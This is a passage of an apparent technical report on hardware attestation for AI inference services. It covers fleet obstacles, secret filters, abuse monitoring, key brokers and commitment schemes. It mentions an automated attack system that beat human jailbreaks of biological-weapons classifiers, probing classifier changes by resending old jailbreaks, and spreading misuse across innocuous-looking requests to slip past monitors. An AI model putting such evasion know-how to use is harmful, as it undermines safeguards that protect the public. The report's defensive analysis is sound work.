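A provider whose servers lose 7.5% of their throughput needs about 8% more GPUs to do the same work (1 / 0.925 ≈ 1.08). That's expensive for a large provider, but Anthropic's improved classifiers added about three times as much to the cost of inference, and FlashProve's proofs add far more. Speed is therefore no longer a main obstacle on NVIDIA's recent GPUs. These tests don't show whether the same is true for models spread over several servers or for other companies' chips.

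### Eight other obstacles

Providers have described some of the remaining obstacles themselves. Others are inferences from how they behave.

| Obstacle | Basis |
|---|---|
| Accelerators without standard TEEs | Documented by Anthropic |
| Mixed fleets and frequent releases | OpenAI documents its mixed hardware; the effect on attestation is mostly inference |
| Secret code, prompts and classifiers | The secrecy is documented; its role in delaying attestation is inference |
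| Evidence that helps attackers | Anthropic documents the general concern; applying it to attestation is inference |
| Abuse monitoring | Documented by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Key management | Documented by Pattern Labs and Anthropic |
| Legal exposure | Inference |
| Weak customer demand | Inference, with evidence on both sides |

### Different chips and frequent releases

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. The gap affected a lot of traffic. According to TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*, Amazon's cloud chief said in December 2025 that the company's own Trainium chips already handled most inference on Bedrock.

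A provider could use the bridged design or newer hardware. Nitro v7 covers both Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs, according to Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků*, and Google has announced a TPU system with hardware-enforced protection. A provider could also send only the customers who want attestation evidence to machines that can produce it. This would limit its freedom to move work between machines, but it wouldn't have to wait until the whole fleet could produce evidence.

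Variety in hardware and cloud suppliers is harder to avoid. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras and several cloud companies among the company's suppliers. OpenAI's fingerprints changed so often that a client might need hundreds of reference values for one model name. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, names software updates as one of the challenges of such systems.

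Measuring each component separately reduces the number of hash values a provider has to publish. Suppose a provider runs 3 kinds of accelerator, 4 firmware versions, 5 builds of the serving program and 3 sets of filters, in any combination. A single hash of the whole configuration could take 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 180 values, and each new build would add 36. With a hash for each component, the provider publishes 3 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 15 values, and each new build adds one.

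The measurement of Anthropic's loader stays the same when the programs it runs change. A client could therefore tell that Anthropic's build server had signed the current program, but not which program it was. Anthropic could partly address this by recording every signed program in a transparency log.

### Secret software and what attackers could learn

Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the source code inside the TEE to be open to audit by all parties, but they allow the model's owner and the cloud provider to share it only with each other, in which case clients can't inspect it. They give three ways to check that the running program matches the source: a reproducible build, tools that compare the compiled program with the source, or a program that an outside party has built and checked.

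A provider could publish the loader, which contains little worth hiding, and keep the rest of its inference code secret. The paper says the image must not contain the owner's secrets, since anyone could extract them, and that one loader can serve many models. Publishing the loader doesn't solve the problem of system prompts and classifiers. Clients want evidence about them, but providers hide them, partly because attackers can study a public filter.

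Even a hash could help an attacker. Anthropic removed parts of its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. The same roadmap describes an automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers. Within 24 to 48 hours, the system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 classifier generations. An outsider with a similar tool would benefit from knowing when a classifier had changed and which servers still ran the old one. A published patch level would likewise show which machines had a known flaw.

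Attackers can already learn some of this by resending an old jailbreak, although they may lose an account with each attempt. The provider can withhold traffic from any machine below the minimum patch level, as Apple does with nodes that run unlisted software. Clients would then see only that each machine meets the minimum, and attackers would find none below it.

### Abuse monitoring in a sealed system

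If the provider can't read its customers' requests, it may not notice that someone is using the model to plan an attack. Anthropic gave this reason in 2026 for ending zero data retention for its most capable models and keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts. A filter that examines each request separately and then deletes it misses the pattern. For example, someone with a stolen customer key can send requests that each look ordinary.

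In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agrees that some risks become visible only across interactions, but it kept zero retention and proposed Private Safety Processing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), automated systems analyse related requests, either on the customer's infrastructure or in storage protected by the customer's keys. OpenAI receives a signal about the type of suspicious activity, but not the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies in August.

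The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still requires 30 days of logs, but customers can keep them in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic's software occasionally scans the logs for 15 minutes. If it finds a problem, it alerts the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the related text.

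Both systems show that monitoring doesn't require the provider's staff to read everything, which considerably weakens this objection. They suit large companies with their own security teams better than anonymous or malicious customers, who may ignore an alert or learn from it that they have been detected.

A sealed system may also need an exception for emergencies. OpenAI has said it may escalate serious risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* asks what would stop a provider from widening the criteria. Attestation offers a partial answer. If the criteria are part of the measured software, widening them changes the measurement, but someone independent would still have to read the criteria.

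### Keys, liability and demand

Attestation-gated release protects weights only as well as the provider protects the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it.

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | It may already support attestation checks | A thief with an administrator's account can change the policy and decrypt the weights |
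| A machine the model's owner controls | A thief in the cloud account can't change the policy | The owner has to build a secure service and check evidence correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Some TEEs have no lasting storage for it |

They read RAND's security levels for model weights as effectively requiring the third option for the most dangerous models.

Old software is another risk. If the provider replaces image 7c3e because of a flaw but the broker still lists it as approved, an attacker who controls a suitable machine can start the old image, obtain the key to the weights with genuine evidence, and then exploit the flaw. The provider therefore has to remove old values from the broker's list promptly, and must approve an old image again before returning to it in an emergency. This is demanding, but providers who want to protect their weights have to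 do it whether or not clients see the evidence.

Legal exposure is more speculative. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many technical risks but don't discuss liability. If a provider signed a statement that filter rules f552 screened the clinic's request when a fault had disabled the filter, the clinic would have a dated, signed record of a false claim. The provider's lawyers might therefore prefer that it sign nothing. The provider could reduce the risk by signing only what the machine measured and stating in its contracts what the signature covers and what happens if someone compromises the hardware. Companies already accept some similar liability when they promise zero retention.

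Sealed systems can also reduce legal trouble. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the copyright case in which a court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. OpenAI would have had far less to hand over if it had kept no readable copies.

Large customers want control over their data. Eight members of a financial-sector group whose roster includes Goldman Sachs and Citi spent months working with Anthropic on questions such as who holds the keys and when a person may look at the data. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, though according to Help Net Security these were large buyers who had volunteered. Anthropic had also acknowledged that its retention policy posed a risk to its business.

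These customers asked who could read their data. Proof of which model or filter handled a request doesn't come up in the reported discussions, and no law requires it, so a provider can satisfy its largest buyers with private processing and leave model identity and safeguards unattested. Weak demand is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to attesting model identity and safeguards than to attesting privacy.

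### Evidence that keeps details secret

A provider doesn't have to choose between publishing its filters and giving clients no evidence about them. It could publish a commitment:

C = H(r ‖ f),

where f is the set of filter rules and r is a secret random number that prevents guessing, like the nonce in AEX's request commitment. If r stays the same, C changes only when the rules do, so clients can detect a change, but attackers can too. If the provider picks a new r for every answer, neither can. After an incident, the provider could still reveal r and f to an auditor, who could confirm which rules had applied.

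A third-party verifier could also examine the full evidence and give clients only a verdict. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that Cohere already uses Intel's service in this way for the platform. To verify safeguards, a third party would need to be able to inspect the provider's classifiers, which providers may resist. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that providers heavily restrict access to model internals and to models without classifiers, although they sometimes give trusted organisations such as METR more access.

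The least revealing option is a coarse claim such as "approved safeguard set active". An auditor would sign a list of approved sets, and measured software in the TEE would sign the claim only if the loaded set was on the list. If the list had 12 entries, an attacker would learn that one of the 12 was running, but not which. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends a similar model for AI files, in which the producer signs claims and users decide whose claims to trust. The list would need an expiry date, or the provider could return to an old set with a known weakness and still make a true claim.

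Anthropic has suggested a feature that could enforce such a claim. Its loader might one day run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier. If clients could verify the loader, an answer would be evidence that the classifier had approved the request, and Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal anything about how the classifier works.

The hospital that refused a service because its filter rules had changed from e310 to f552 would need a different acceptance policy, because a coarse claim wouldn't let its client compare the current rules with the audited ones. The hospital could accept any approved set of rules, provided that the auditor had tested weights d902 with every set on the list and published the lowest score.
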